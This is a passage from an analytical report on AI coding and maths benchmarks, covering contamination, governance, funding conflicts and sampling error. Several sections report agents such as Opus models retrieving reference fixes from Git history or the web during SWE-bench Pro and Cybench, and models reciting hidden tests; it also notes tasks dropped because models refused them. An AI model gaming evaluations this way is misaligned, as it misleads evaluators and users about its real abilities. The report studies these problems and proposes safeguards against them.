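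Other comparisons of material from before and after a model's training cutoff give mixed results. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published scientific findings, found no consistent advantage on findings from before the cutoff. GPT-5 scored 38.6 on older tasks of medium difficulty and 31.7 on newer ones, but on hard tasks it scored 18.2 on older ones and 22.5 on newer ones. With 40 tasks and wide margins of error, this comparison could easily miss a moderate effect. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) measured a signal of memorisation rather than test scores, and found it 5 to 15 points lower for annual benchmarks published after a model's cutoff.

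### Signs of leakage in recent models

Benchmark leakage is easier to demonstrate when a model reproduces the test. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested four base models, which have had only their initial training on large amounts of text. They gave each model a few solved examples and one question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with the next problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, in their original order and including a typing error from the original. Across all its runs, it reproduced 96% of the exercises together with their reference solutions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

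Qin and colleagues then recalculated the models' scores on 20 benchmarks, marking every recited item as wrong. ERNIE's average dropped from 85.2 to 68.6, and it went from first of the four models to last. Like the last row of the table above, this adjustment assumes that the model could not have answered any recited item by itself, so the drop of 16.6 points is closer to an upper limit on the inflation from those items than to an estimate of it.

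The same problem seems to affect Terminal-Bench. One of its tasks asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and doesn't specify how high or low each voice may go. When Qin and colleagues asked the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. Music textbooks also give vocal ranges, so one match could be a guess. But on 34 of 66 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules found only in the hidden tests, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on 6. When the models were solving the tasks rather than listing instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro did so on 9 of 63 and Kimi K3 on 1 of 63.

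An automatic judge produced these counts and may have mistaken some sensible guesses for memorization. Such errors would less easily explain the difference between two versions of the same model. In an earlier study that Qin and colleagues set out to replicate, Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict one of the hidden rules, and Kimi K3.1 Pro still followed the old rule.

### Looking up the answer during the test

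An agent with a terminal can search for an answer it doesn't remember. NIST, the US government's standards agency, examined records of models attempting 40 hacking challenges from the Cybench benchmark. GPT-5 found an answer or walkthrough online in three cases and o3 in one. NIST also reports a test by Scale AI in which blocking Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, lowered models' performance by about 15%.

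When coding tasks are mined from real projects, an agent may also find the fix in the project's Git history. The containers for SWE-bench Pro included the full history, which contained the reference solution. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve's audit found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 cheated in more than 12% of the SWE-bench Pro attempts it reviewed, while most models ignored the history.

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* gives a much higher figure for a later model. An auditing agent classified 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successful runs on SWE-bench Pro as having retrieved the fix instead of working it out. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since Jain counts only successes and includes answers from the web. Jain works for Cursor, which sells a coding agent that competes with Anthropic's. Opus might have solved some of these tasks without looking up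 the fix, but its score dropped sharply after Cursor closed off the history and restricted internet access, so many of the successes evidently depended on lookups.

Looking up answers can also change the order of a leaderboard. Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied fixes from the project history. The Decoder reports that Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Other differences between the two benchmarks may explain some of the change. The index has since dropped DeepSWE too. Version 2.1, described in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, uses FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench and SWE Atlas.

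Evaluators can block most lookups with fairly little effort. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI gives agents no network access and deletes all project history after the bug report. This removes the fix but keeps the earlier history, which a programmer might consult to see why someone wrote the code that way. Cline-bench removes Git, which is safer but takes away a tool programmers use every day.

Terminal-Bench 3.0 allows internet access in the belief that agents show their abilities best with a full set of tools. People who do this work professionally look up documentation and download software, and an agent that can't may fail for reasons that would never arise on the job. Agents are told not to look for solutions or hints to the specific task. Terminal-Bench calls this "surprisingly effective" but gives no figures.

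Even an agent that follows the instruction may come across an answer by accident. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes between search results that merely name the benchmark, pages that provide the context of a question, and pages that contain both the question and its answer. An agent looking for documentation could find any of these. Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks for version 4.0, two of them because their solutions were public. If a benchmark allows internet access, someone therefore has to keep checking whether solutions have appeared online.

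### Canary strings, private splits and fresh tasks

Blocking lookups doesn't stop a model from using answers it learned in training. The easiest protection against that is a **canary string**, the marker text that Terminal-Bench requires in every submission so that AI developers can filter the submissions out of their training data. Evaluators can also ask a model to complete the string. If it can, it was probably trained on the files.

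But a canary works only if developers filter for it, and people can copy a task without it. It also can't protect the original source of a mined task. Django's own files, for example, don't contain the string. Despite Terminal-Bench's canaries, Kimi K3.1 Pro appears to have learned many of the hidden rules. OpenAI also recommends putting published benchmarks behind a password, which stops web crawlers from collecting the files but doesn't stop people from sharing them.

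Scale AI also tried to use copyright law to keep SWE-bench Pro out of training data. It chose public projects with licences such as the GPL, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Scale Labs thinks companies are unlikely to train on such code. The licences do not physically prevent it, though, and in February OpenAI found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro. It was rarer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

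SWE-bench Pro's stronger protection is its division into three parts, which Scale Labs confirms:

| Part | Tasks | Source | What Scale AI publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 public projects | Tasks and scores |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other public projects | Neither |
| Private | 276 | 18 startup codebases | Scores only |

The held-out split protects against benchmark leakage but not source exposure, since its projects are public. The private tasks protect against both. At launch, GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public tasks and 14.9% on the private ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 17.8%. Scale Labs treats the private scores as a more realistic measure of how well the models handle unfamiliar code. But the startups' code may be harder, so we can't attribute the whole drop to contamination.

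The held-out tasks allow a fairer comparison, because Scale Labs built them to mirror the public ones and reserved them to detect overfitting. If a model did much better on the public tasks, leakage would be the likely reason. Scale AI doesn't plan to publish the held-out results on its leaderboards, so outsiders can't make this comparison.

Evaluators can also use **fresh tasks**, created after the models' training cutoffs. *Harness or Model?* (2026) describes how one team did this for a private set of coding tasks. The latest cutoff among the models it tested was 31 January 2026, for Opus 4.8. The team added a 30-day margin and accepted only problems dated 2 March or later. Before each run, it checked that the company's server was providing the intended model, because an unannounced switch to one with a later cutoff would have ruined the comparison. The team acknowledges that a model could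 still have seen the problems in ways the dates don't reveal.

Fresh tasks soon become old because a model with an April training cutoff may have seen anything published in March. The benchmark's maker therefore needs a steady supply of new problems, each with a working environment and reliable tests. Chen and colleagues point out that such collections also tend to be small and cover a limited range of issues. Because each batch contains different problems, a rise in scores between batches could mean either better models or easier tasks.

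Writing tasks privately avoids most of the exposure that comes from using public sources. OpenAI says this approach reduced the risk in GDPval but is resource-intensive. The protection lasts only while the tasks remain private. Datacurve, for example, published DeepSWE's tasks in May 2026. Later that year, Gavin and Justin Lo changed the requirements or starting code of 89 of them to create MaxxBench. When Qin and colleagues ran both sets, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% on the originals and 68.0% on the altered tasks, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The altered tasks could be somewhat harder, but the drops are also consistent with overfitting to the published versions.

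AI companies sometimes deal with the problem after testing by leaving out tasks that their model seems to remember. *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that Anthropic did this for Opus 4.7's scores on three SWE-bench collections. This is better than ignoring the problem, but if companies exclude different tasks, their scores are not strictly comparable.

### Using the same tasks for training and testing

Most benchmark makers try to keep their tasks out of training data, but Pash invited developers to use cline-bench's tasks for training as well as evaluation. He argues that the major labs already collect similar data for their own use. Open tasks would give everyone else the same kind of material. He also objects to companies that defend their agents with private benchmarks, because nobody else can inspect the tasks or reproduce the results.

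These are good reasons to publish training data, but training models on the tasks conflicts with using them as a test. If a model has trained on a task, a pass may show only that it remembers the solution. Someone comparing two models would also need to know which had trained on cline-bench, and companies rarely disclose this. FAUN.dev lists OpenAI and Mistral among the project's participants, and both develop models that could appear in its results.

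Cline could resolve the conflict by assigning tasks to training or testing before releasing them. It should assign whole projects rather than individual tasks, because a model that trains on some of a project's tasks learns a lot about the code used in the others. Scale AI did this when it took the three parts of SWE-bench Pro from separate projects. But keeping the test tasks secret would break Pash's promise that the benchmark would be open to everyone.

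Releasing the tasks in dated batches would keep that promise. Evaluators could test models on each new batch as soon as it appeared, and developers could train on it afterwards. A score would count only for models that Cline's partners had finished training before the release. This would require a regular supply of new tasks, and Cline has not shown that it can provide one.

### Openness and secrecy

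Publishing tasks and keeping them secret protect against different problems. When tasks are public, outsiders can find broken tests and unclear instructions. Terminal-Bench fixed 19 tasks for version 4.0, some of them after reports from users, and anyone can read how it handled each report. Public tests even help to detect contamination. Qin and colleagues could recognise the hidden rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro's answers only because they could read Terminal-Bench's tests.

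Secrecy keeps a score meaningful for longer, but readers have to take the maker's word that the tasks are sound, the scoring is fair, and no developer has had special access. Secrecy is also incomplete, because when an evaluator tests a model that runs on its developer's servers, the instructions pass through those servers and the developer could in principle keep them.

A benchmark with matching public and held-out tasks gets much of the benefit of both. Outsiders can audit the public tasks, and if the maker built both parts in the same way, the faults they find are a reasonable guide to faults in the hidden part. The held-out scores can then show whether progress on the public tasks is real, but only if the maker publishes them. Scale AI could show how much of the rapid rise in SWE-bench Pro's public scores carries over by running the same models on the 858 tasks it has held back.

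## Deciding who controls the task set and who pays

Scale AI alone decides whether outsiders see how models score on the 858 held-out tasks of SWE-bench Pro. Every benchmark involves decisions like this, and they come down to five powers:

- admitting a task
- changing or removing a task
- seeing tasks and answers that aren't public
- publishing scores
- declaring the benchmark obsolete

One organisation can hold all five, but several often share them, and a funder may receive some in return for its money. The table covers four benchmarks, two of which this report has not yet described. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI built with funding from OpenAI. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by having visitors ask a question and vote for one of two anonymous answers.

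| Benchmark | Who admits tasks | Who changes or removes them | Who sees unpublished tasks | Who publishes scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Its reviewers and senior reviewers | The project team, in public | Nobody, because the tasks are public | The project team, and anyone else who runs it |
| FrontierCode | Cognition | Cognition | Cognition and Artificial Analysis | Cognition and Artificial Analysis |
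| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | Epoch AI | Epoch AI, and OpenAI for part of the set | Epoch AI, and OpenAI for its own models |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors, who write the questions | No fixed set, but Arena decides which models appear | Arena, and companies whose models receive the questions | Arena |

The table leaves out the power to declare a benchmark obsolete because nobody formally holds it. In practice, any organisation whose recommendations other people follow has that power.

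### How Terminal-Bench changes its tasks

Anyone can report a faulty task to Terminal-Bench. The team publicly records whether the fault is real, and someone reviews the fix. Each task has its own changelog. The announcement of version 3.0 names the eight senior reviewers but not their employers.

Version 4.0 fixed 19 tasks whose instructions, environments or verifiers were unreliable or didn't match. Terminal-Bench gives four reasons for removing another eight:

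- Two were saturated, meaning that every model in the latest generation of every family solved them five times out of five.
- Two made models refuse to do the work.
- Two had solutions that were publicly available.
- Two had quality or compatibility problems that nobody had resolved.

Removing a few tasks can change the ranking. The best agent on version 3.0 passed 34.4% of 74 tasks. Dropping two tasks that it always passed would lower its score to 32.6%, while dropping two that it always refused would raise it to 35.4%. The second-best agent was only 0.6 points behind, so removing a single task that the best agent completes and the second-best refuses could swap them.

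One argument for removing tasks that models refuse is that a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the work. But a company that needs the work done would count a refusal as a failure, and Artificial Analysis scores it as zero. Both rules are reasonable, but they favour different models, so it matters that Terminal-Bench publishes its reasons.

The team also changed what its version numbers mean. Each position in a number such as 4.1.0 now shows what an evaluator has to do with existing results.

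- **First number: rerun.** The tasks changed, or the tools, time or computing power available to the agent did. Agents have to attempt the tasks again.
- **Second number: regrade.** Only the verifiers changed, so the evaluator can apply the new ones to the work that agents have already done.
- **Third number: reuse.** The change affected something like documentation, and the old scores still stand.

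Version 4.1 kept the 66 tasks from 4.0 but corrected verifiers that had rejected valid solutions and made others harder to cheat. Artificial Analysis regraded the saved output from each attempt with the new verifiers, and kept the old score where that was impossible. Running every agent again would have cost far more, and random variation between runs would have made the effect of the repairs harder to see.

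The version numbers can mislead readers who expect a new first number to mean a new benchmark. Version 3.0 was largely a new collection of tasks, while 4.0 is mostly the 3.0 tasks with repairs and an eight-hour limit for each attempt. Scores on the two versions still can't be compared directly.

### What Terminal-Bench's sponsors might influence

Terminal-Bench lists ten sponsors for version 3.0. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models compete on benchmarks like this one, and companies that sell training data, such as Scale AI, Snorkel AI and Turing.

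Snorkel has the most roles. It contributes tasks, supports the project through a grants programme and, by its own account, employs one of the senior reviewers, Justin Bauer. Bauer's post on Terminal-Bench 4.0 ends by advertising Terminal-Bench+, a Snorkel dataset. In October 2026 Snorkel raised its commitment to open-benchmark grants from $3 million to $30 million, so more projects may soon have a data vendor as a funder. Turing has a similar interest, since it says in its post on Terminal-Bench 3.0 that the same design principles shape the training data it builds.

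These connections give the companies a motive and an opportunity to influence the benchmark, but there is no public evidence that a sponsor got a task admitted or removed. The sponsors that develop models are rivals, and each could object to a change that favoured another. Their rivalry is less of a safeguard where their interests agree. For example, they might all prefer to drop tasks that their models refuse. Data vendors also share an interest, since each benefits if the benchmark rewards the kind of work it sells data for.

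The public record helps outsiders check changes to tasks, but it can't show what sponsors and organisers discuss in private. The sponsor list doesn't give amounts, so readers can't tell whether the project could continue if any one of them withdrew.

Funding may have more effect on which models appear on the leaderboard. All eight results in the version 3.0 announcement are for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX AI and Z.ai, the same four AI companies that helped fund the leaderboard runs for version 4.0. Google sponsored version 3.0 but had no model among the eight. The overlap is weak evidence, because an evaluator with a limited budget might have chosen these models anyway.

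Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, has also influenced the tasks directly. Terminal-Bench 2.1 changed 26 tasks, and its maintainers acknowledge taking many of the changes from Z.ai's corrected version. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re, who had helped make the repairs, compared 19 agents before and after them. Scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958). This correlation doesn't show whether Z.ai's own models gained a place or two.

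### Companies and indexes that decide which benchmark counts

OpenAI has had a large influence on which version of SWE-bench people use, though it does not own the benchmark. It selected the tasks for SWE-bench Verified in 2024, recommended SWE-bench Pro instead in February 2026, and withdrew that recommendation in July. The Decoder reports that OpenAI did not name a replacement in July and asked the industry to build new benchmarks with experienced developers.

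Anyone can still run either benchmark, so OpenAI's power depends on others following its advice. Because OpenAI published its audits, people can judge whether the faults it found justify abandoning a benchmark on which its own agent had done badly. They would have had much less evidence if OpenAI had only stopped reporting the scores.

Cognition has more direct control over FrontierCode. It chooses the tasks, keeps them private, and uses them to score its own model, SWE-2, alongside competitors' models. The update to version 2.0 did not favour SWE-2. However, Cognition's model developers could in principle study the tasks, which its competitors can't do. There is no evidence that they have, but outsiders can't check.

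Lu and colleagues opened FrontierCode's evaluation to other model makers from the start. Artificial Analysis now runs the same 132 tasks, with three attempts per task and its own choice of judge model. These runs are a useful check on the scores Cognition publishes, but not on whether the rubrics are fair, because Artificial Analysis uses Cognition's rubrics too.

Artificial Analysis has considerable power of its own, because many readers look at its combined indexes rather than individual benchmarks. Its Coding Agent Index averages three tests with equal weight. One measures how well agents change existing code, and Artificial Analysis has replaced it three times since the index began in May 2026, most recently with a newer version of the same benchmark.

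| Index version | Month introduced | Test of code changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2026 | A hard selection from SWE-bench Pro |
| 1.1 | June 2026 | DeepSWE |
| 2.0 | October 2026 | FrontierCode 1.1 |
| 2.1 | November 2026 | FrontierCode 2.0 |

The first replacement came about a month before OpenAI published its audit. Codex with GPT-5.5 then gained 11 points on the index, although the agent itself had not improved. Codex had scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro. The lowest of its other results reported by The Decoder is 64. If that was its score on DeepSWE, one third of the index rose by 33 points, which accounts for the whole 11-point gain.

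Dropping SWE-bench Pro was reasonable, because keeping it would have rewarded models for copying solutions from the projects' history. Artificial Analysis also publishes a dated history of its changes, but the October entry only describes FrontierCode and doesn't explain why it was a better choice than DeepSWE. An explanation would be useful because Cognition's Devin is also one of the agents that Artificial Analysis compares.

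These choices also affect more general rankings. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes version 5.0 of its broader index, in which FrontierCode accounts for 15% of the score, Terminal-Bench for 10% and Terminal-Bench-Science for 15%. Five of the index's nine tests, which together make up 60% of the score, use private tasks that readers can't inspect.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

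Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems, while no other model had solved more than about 2%. Epoch AI updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support only after OpenAI announced this result.

*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying. Epoch AI had asked them to sign confidentiality agreements and to avoid discussing the problems by email. The post argues that most of them therefore expected the questions and answers to stay fully private.

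Epoch AI set out the terms in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*:

- OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them.
- OpenAI could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a holdout set of 50.
- Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and answers with anyone else.
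- Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly, and received it shortly before the o3 announcement.

Epoch AI accepted that it had handled the disclosure badly. Its agreement allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but it told only some of them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said in a reply to the LessWrong post that the organisation should have negotiated harder for openness, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems.

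Commenters doubted that this was enough. One of the mathematicians asked how anyone would check that OpenAI had kept its word, even if the agreement were in writing. Others pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems. It could run them on many experimental models and keep the changes that raised the score, while competitors would have to wait for Epoch AI to test their models.

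This second objection is harder to answer, because using a benchmark to compare versions of a model is a normal part of development. Besiroglu replied that AI companies themselves benefit from tests their models haven't seen. That is true, but the only company with access still has an advantage.

A holdout set protects better than a promise, but Epoch AI's wasn't ready when OpenAI announced the o3 result. Besiroglu's reply described the set as if it already existed, while Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said the organisation was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately but could not vouch for it before an independent test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

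The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI later tested it. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* attributes much of the difference to OpenAI having used more computing power for its earlier result than the public version uses. The lower score therefore isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, but it does show why a funder's own result should not be the only one.

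Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now carries a notice that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. The unequal access remains, but readers can take it into account.

According to the same page, Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the set, and in June 2026 it corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Very few people had been able to check the set for errors.

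A newer collection largely avoids the dispute about access because its problems are unsolved, so a funder can't get the answers in advance. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that mathematicians propose the problems, an editorial board decides which are important enough, and a computer must be able to check any solution.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena began as a university project in 2023. It turns visitors' votes into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of estimating strength from pairwise contests. On the usual scale for such scores,

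probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means that a model wins about 64% of its contests, and a lead of 11 points means about 52%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million contests between models and argued that Arena's rules favoured a few large companies. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena, and they disclosed this.

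Singh and colleagues' best-known finding is that a company could privately test several unreleased versions of a model under false names, see how each scored, and publish only one result. They counted 27 such versions from Meta before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic groups.

The best of several scores is too high on average, because part of its lead is luck. If a company entered 27 identical copies of a model, and each score had a margin of error of 20 points either way, the best copy would score about 20 points too high on average. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them.

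Arena replied that the margins of error for the two copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company exploits noise when it publishes only its best score.

Arena's reply about the size of the effect is more convincing. Singh and colleagues had simulated the advantage, but Arena pointed out that they chose the spread of the scores themselves. Their results are also inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one part of the paper and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, and noted that the advantage shrinks towards zero as people vote on the released model.

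Some of the gain from private testing is real, because a company that tests several versions may find one that people prefer. But if it releases a different version from the one it tested, the score doesn't apply to the product customers get.

The two sides also disagreed about who receives the data from Arena's visitors. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, shared 29.7%. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9%. Most of this dispute is about definitions, because the 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight models brings Singh and colleagues' total to 38.6%, close to Arena's.

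Access to Arena's data can be valuable. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena correctly replied that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the live leaderboard. It is still good evidence that the data help with the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask.

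Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many versions as Arena's system could handle, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. But it promised to state explicitly that every company could test several versions, which suggests that the earlier policy was unclear about this. The table compares the paper's five recommendations with the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as of April 2026.

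| Recommendation | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Private results go only to the company, which can withdraw a model during testing |
| Limit the number of private versions | Every company may test several, with no fixed limit |
| Retire proprietary and open models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Choose models for contests more fairly | Usually equal chances, but new and leading models can appear more often |
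| List the models that Arena has retired | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena also marks a score as preliminary if the votes came from private testing, and removes the label once enough people have voted on the released model. This deals with much of the statistical problem, but access to data remains unequal. Arena still shares conversations with companies that test unreleased models, and a company with more versions in the system receives more conversations.

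The companies whose models Arena ranks are now also among its paying customers. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualised revenue in June 2026, eight months after launch. There is no evidence that paying customers get better scores, but a mistake that favours one of them would now be harder to dismiss as an accident.

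### DeltaScience's attempt to divide the powers

One possible remedy is to give different powers to different bodies. *DeltaScience* (2026) describes a benchmark for scientific work whose governance has three parts.

- **DeltaScience Benchmark** sets the standards, decides which tasks to admit and publishes new versions. It is a nonprofit operation and may not sell the tasks or use them to train models.
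- **Playground** accepts tasks from the public, runs competitions for task authors and handles their rewards.
- **Bohrium** provides the computers on which agents attempt the tasks. It has no say in which tasks the benchmark admits.

This arrangement should reduce some of the conflicts found elsewhere. The people who reward contributors for submitting tasks would not decide which tasks are good enough, and the company providing the computers could not drop tasks that are inconvenient to run.

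The team has used the system for one full release, version 1.0, which has 65 private tasks. Eleven combinations of model and agent software attempted each task five times, for a total of 3,575 runs. These runs show that the testing works on a large scale, but not that the three parts are independent.

The contributor list gives reason for doubt. DP Technology, a Chinese company that develops AI for science, employs 13 of the 20 people credited with writing and reviewing tasks, all nine who worked on the infrastructure and analysis, and four of the six advisers and leaders. One of its employees is in both of the first two groups. The benchmark's website and submission portal both use Bohrium's web address.

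Separate names for the three parts don't prevent a conflict of interest if colleagues run all of them. A new project may have to rely on one company's staff, though, and some of these staff also have university posts. DeltaScience could make the separation more convincing by having people from outside DP Technology decide which tasks to admit, and by publishing how often they reject the company's own tasks. Because the tasks are private, it would also need an outside group to audit them.

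### What a benchmark should disclose

Few benchmarks can avoid conflicts of interest entirely, because the organisations with the money and expertise to build them often develop models or sell data. These organisations can still disclose enough for people to judge how serious a conflict is. The cases above suggest seven things to disclose.

- **Funding:** who paid for the tasks and who paid for the test runs, how much, and on what conditions. Contributors should know this before they start work.
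- **Access:** who owns the tasks, and which companies can see unpublished questions or answers.
- **Decision-makers:** who admits and removes tasks, who employs them, and whether they step aside when their employer has an interest.
- **Origin of tasks:** which organisation contributed each task, and whether it sells similar data to AI companies.
- **Changes:** what the makers changed or removed, why, and how much each model's score moved as a result.
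- **Private tests:** how many versions of a model its developer tested before publishing a score, and what happened to the other results.
- **Sales:** what the benchmark's maker sells to the companies it ranks.

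## Choosing a benchmark and reading its scores

Suppose a company wants a coding agent to handle maintenance tickets on its own web application. For each candidate, it has found one score from Terminal-Bench 4.1, a community-built benchmark, and one from FrontierCode 2.0, a vendor-built benchmark. Artificial Analysis runs both for its Coding Agent Index, so the company can at least compare scores that one evaluator produced under published rules.

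| | Terminal-Bench 4.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | Hard terminal work in several fields | Changes to open-source projects |
| Tasks | 66, public | 132, private |
| Attempts per task | 3 | 3 |
| Score for one attempt | Pass or fail | Zero if a blocker fails, otherwise 70–100% |

### What to check before the numbers

The buyer should start by writing down the intended use: the kinds of ticket, how long an agent may run, and who will check its work. Huang (2026) points out in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* that the best agent can differ depending on whether success is measured on the benchmark's own mix of tasks, on another mix, or relative to cost. FrontierCode is the closer match for web maintenance, while Terminal-Bench would suit a company whose staff move live databases or train models.

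Both benchmarks' makers **favoured hard tasks**, so neither score estimates the share of the company's tickets that an agent would complete.

The buyer should then look for audits of the exact version of each benchmark. Terminal-Bench keeps a public record of reported faults and repairs, while a buyer relying on FrontierCode has to trust Cognition's own checks. If one of the scores had come from SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of its tasks are broken would be reason enough to ignore a small lead.

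**Access to answers** matters on both benchmarks because agents can use the internet, though Artificial Analysis gives zero to any attempt that copied a published solution. When Cursor blocked access to the answers in a test on SWE-bench Pro, the score of Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus's lead grew from 12 points to 19, so access to answers had made the lead look smaller.

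The last thing to check is the **agent software and time limits**. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard lists several models with both their developer's own agent and the plain Terminus 2 agent.

| Model | Developer's own agent | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% |
| Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 74.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored eight points higher in the plain agent, while the other three scored higher in their own. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found larger differences in older SWE-bench Verified submissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores varied by 29.8 points across nine agents, and which agent did better sometimes depended on the model. Different teams built these agents at different times, so the software alone may not explain the whole range. Even so, a company should look for a score from the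 same combination of model and software that it would buy.

Scores also depend on computing resources. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a six-point difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the least resources. Leading models rarely need the full eight hours that Terminal-Bench now allows, but a company that would stop an agent after 30 minutes should expect worse results.

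Some agents switch to another model when the first one refuses a task. Artificial Analysis scores the finished work like any other, so part of a model's score can come from a different model.

### Sampling error

A benchmark contains only some of the tasks that its makers could have included. If we treat its n tasks as a random sample of similar work, a model with pass rate p has a 95% margin of error of about

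1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The best agent on Terminal-Bench 3.0 passed about 34% of 74 tasks. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 / 74) = 0.108, or about 11 points, so the agent's pass rate on all such work could plausibly be between 23% and 45%. For a score of 50%, the margin is 12 points on Terminal-Bench 4.1, 9 on FrontierCode 2.0 and 4 on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 2.7 points on FrontierCode 2.0, well within the 9-point margin.

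The formula assumes one attempt per task. With K attempts, as Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the variance of a score is

(variance between tasks + variance between runs / K) / n

More attempts per task reduce only the random variation between runs. In Miller's example, where task difficulty is spread evenly, six attempts per task narrow the margin of error by a third, and unlimited attempts would narrow it by only about 42%. So the sampling error on Terminal-Bench 3.0 is at most 11 points, but repeated attempts can't bring it close to zero.

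Leaderboards often show much smaller margins of error. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, they range from 2.0 to 2.9 points, with five attempts at each of 89 tasks. Snorkel AI describes Terminal-Bench's margins as 95% confidence intervals. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) criticises the Terminal-Bench paper for using intervals that cover only the variation between runs.

The current leaderboard's figures support this reading. Fable 5 scored 83.1% on 89 tasks with five attempts at each, or 445 attempts in total. Even if every attempt had been on a different task, the margin would be 3.5 points, and reusing the same 89 tasks can only widen it. The published margin is 2.0 points, so it can't include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

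NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes between accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions and accuracy on the broader universe of similar questions. The smaller margin, 2.0, applies to the first, so it is still useful for judging whether Fable 5 would get about the same score on a second run of Terminal-Bench. A buyer needs the wider margin because they care about other tasks.

Many results lack even the narrow margin, because the evaluator ran the agent only once. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each setup ten times on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the models' sampling randomness to zero did not remove the variation.

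Even the wider margin understates the uncertainty, for two reasons. The makers didn't draw the tasks at random from a list of real work, so the formula can't account for bias in how they chose them. Tasks from the same source also tend to resemble each other, so a model that is good at Django work, for example, will do better on all of SWE-bench's many Django tasks. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the margin on one reading test.

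### Comparing two models on the same tasks

When two models attempt the same tasks, their separate margins of error exaggerate the uncertainty about which is better. An unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels out when the scores are compared. The comparison depends on the tasks where the two models' results differ.

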